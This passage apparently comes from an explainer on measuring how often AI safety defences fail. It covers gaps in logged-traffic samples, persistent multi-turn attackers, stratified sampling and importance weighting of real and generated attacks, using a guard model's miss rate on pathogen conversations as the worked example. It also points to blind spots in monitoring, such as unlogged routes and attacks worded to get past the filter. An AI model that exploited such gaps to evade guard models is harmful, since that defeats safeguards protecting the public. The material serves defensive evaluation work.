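Collecting more data doesn't help with attacks that never enter the sample. The GPT-5.6 simulation left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations containing images or other media. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and developer traffic through OpenAI's API. Careful attackers may prefer some of these routes for their privacy, so their attacks may be left out more often than ordinary traffic, and the rule of three can't be used to bound how common they are.

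Old conversations also can't show how people will attack a new model. Suppose someone is prepared to send twenty messages seeking help with a pathogen, but gives up when the old model refuses at the fifth. The simulation can show whether the new model would also refuse at the fifth message, but the log doesn't contain the fifteen that were never sent. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns in early experiments, but they were estimating overall rates, which a few persistent attackers would barely affect. A new model may also have abilities that nobody had reason to ask its predecessor about.

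### Weighting real and generated attacks together

Williams and colleagues suggest studying rare failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, but they have not yet tried it. Suppose a filter flags 1% of turns as suspicious and a developer can grade 10,000 turns. Harassment violations make up 0.8% of the flagged turns and about 0.6 per 100,000 of the rest, which gives the same overall rate of 8.6 per 100,000.

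With a plain random sample, the estimate has a standard error of about 9.3 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. If the developer instead grades 5,000 suspicious turns and 5,000 others, it should find about 40 violations among the suspicious ones. It then multiplies the suspicious group's violation rate by 0.01 and the other group's by 0.99, and adds the results. This reduces the standard error to about 3.7 per 100,000.

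The drawback is that the 5,000 unsuspicious turns sampled will usually contain no violations, which by the rule of three only shows that the violation rate among all unsuspicious turns is below about 60 per 100,000. Those turns include any attacks worded to get past the filter.

The same correction can combine real and generated attacks. If p(x) is the probability of attack x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, each result gets the weight

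w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Weighting each test result by p(x)/q(x) replaces the test's own frequencies, q(x), with those of real traffic, p(x). This works only if q(x) is above zero for every attack that people really send, because a missing attack has no result to weight. A developer also can't know p(x) for generated text, because nobody knows how likely real users are to write one exact prompt. In practice, developers have to weight kinds of attack instead, using real traffic to estimate each kind's share and generated examples to help measure how often the defence fails on it.

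Suppose a log of 100,000 attacks contains ten pathogen conversations, and a guard model misses 1% of the other attacks and three of those ten. Three out of ten is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The developer then generates 1,000 more pathogen conversations, and the guard misses 300. Simply pooling everything gives a miss rate of 1.29%, which is too high because the generated conversations are far more common in the pool than in real use. With the correct weights, the rate is

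0.9999 × 1% + 0.0001 × 30% ≈ 1.003%.

The generated examples narrow the estimated miss rate for pathogen conversations to between 27% and 33%, but only if they are as hard to detect as real ones. Even ten real cases provide a rough check on this. If the guard had missed eight of them, a true miss rate of 30% would be very unlikely, and the developer should conclude that the generated examples were too easy to detect.

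If the log contained no pathogen conversations, the rule of three would put their share at no more than about 3 in 100,000 attacks. With a miss rate of 30%, fewer than one in 100,000 attacks would be a pathogen conversation that got through. That limit applies only to the kinds of users whose conversations are in the log.

These weights are right for estimating how often a defence fails, but the resulting rate can hide the most harmful failures. In the example, the pathogen conversations raise the overall miss rate by only about 0.003 percentage points. To estimate expected harm, the developer would multiply each kind's share by its miss rate and by the damage a success would do. If one successful pathogen conversation did as much damage as a million ordinary successes, the three pathogen conversations missed in the log would account for more than 99.9% of the expected harm. A developer training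 the guard would then have good reason to include far more pathogen conversations than real traffic contains.
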